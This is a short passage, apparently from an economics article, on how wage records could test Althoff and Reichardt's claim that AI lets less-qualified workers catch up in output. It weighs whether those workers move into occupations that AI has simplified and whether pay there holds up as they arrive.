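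Wage records could eventually show whether Althoff and Reichardt are right. If they are, people without the usual qualifications should start moving into occupations that AI has simplified, and earn more there than in their old jobs. If these workers don't move, or if pay in those occupations falls as fast as they arrive, the gap in output will have closed without much benefit to the people who caught up.
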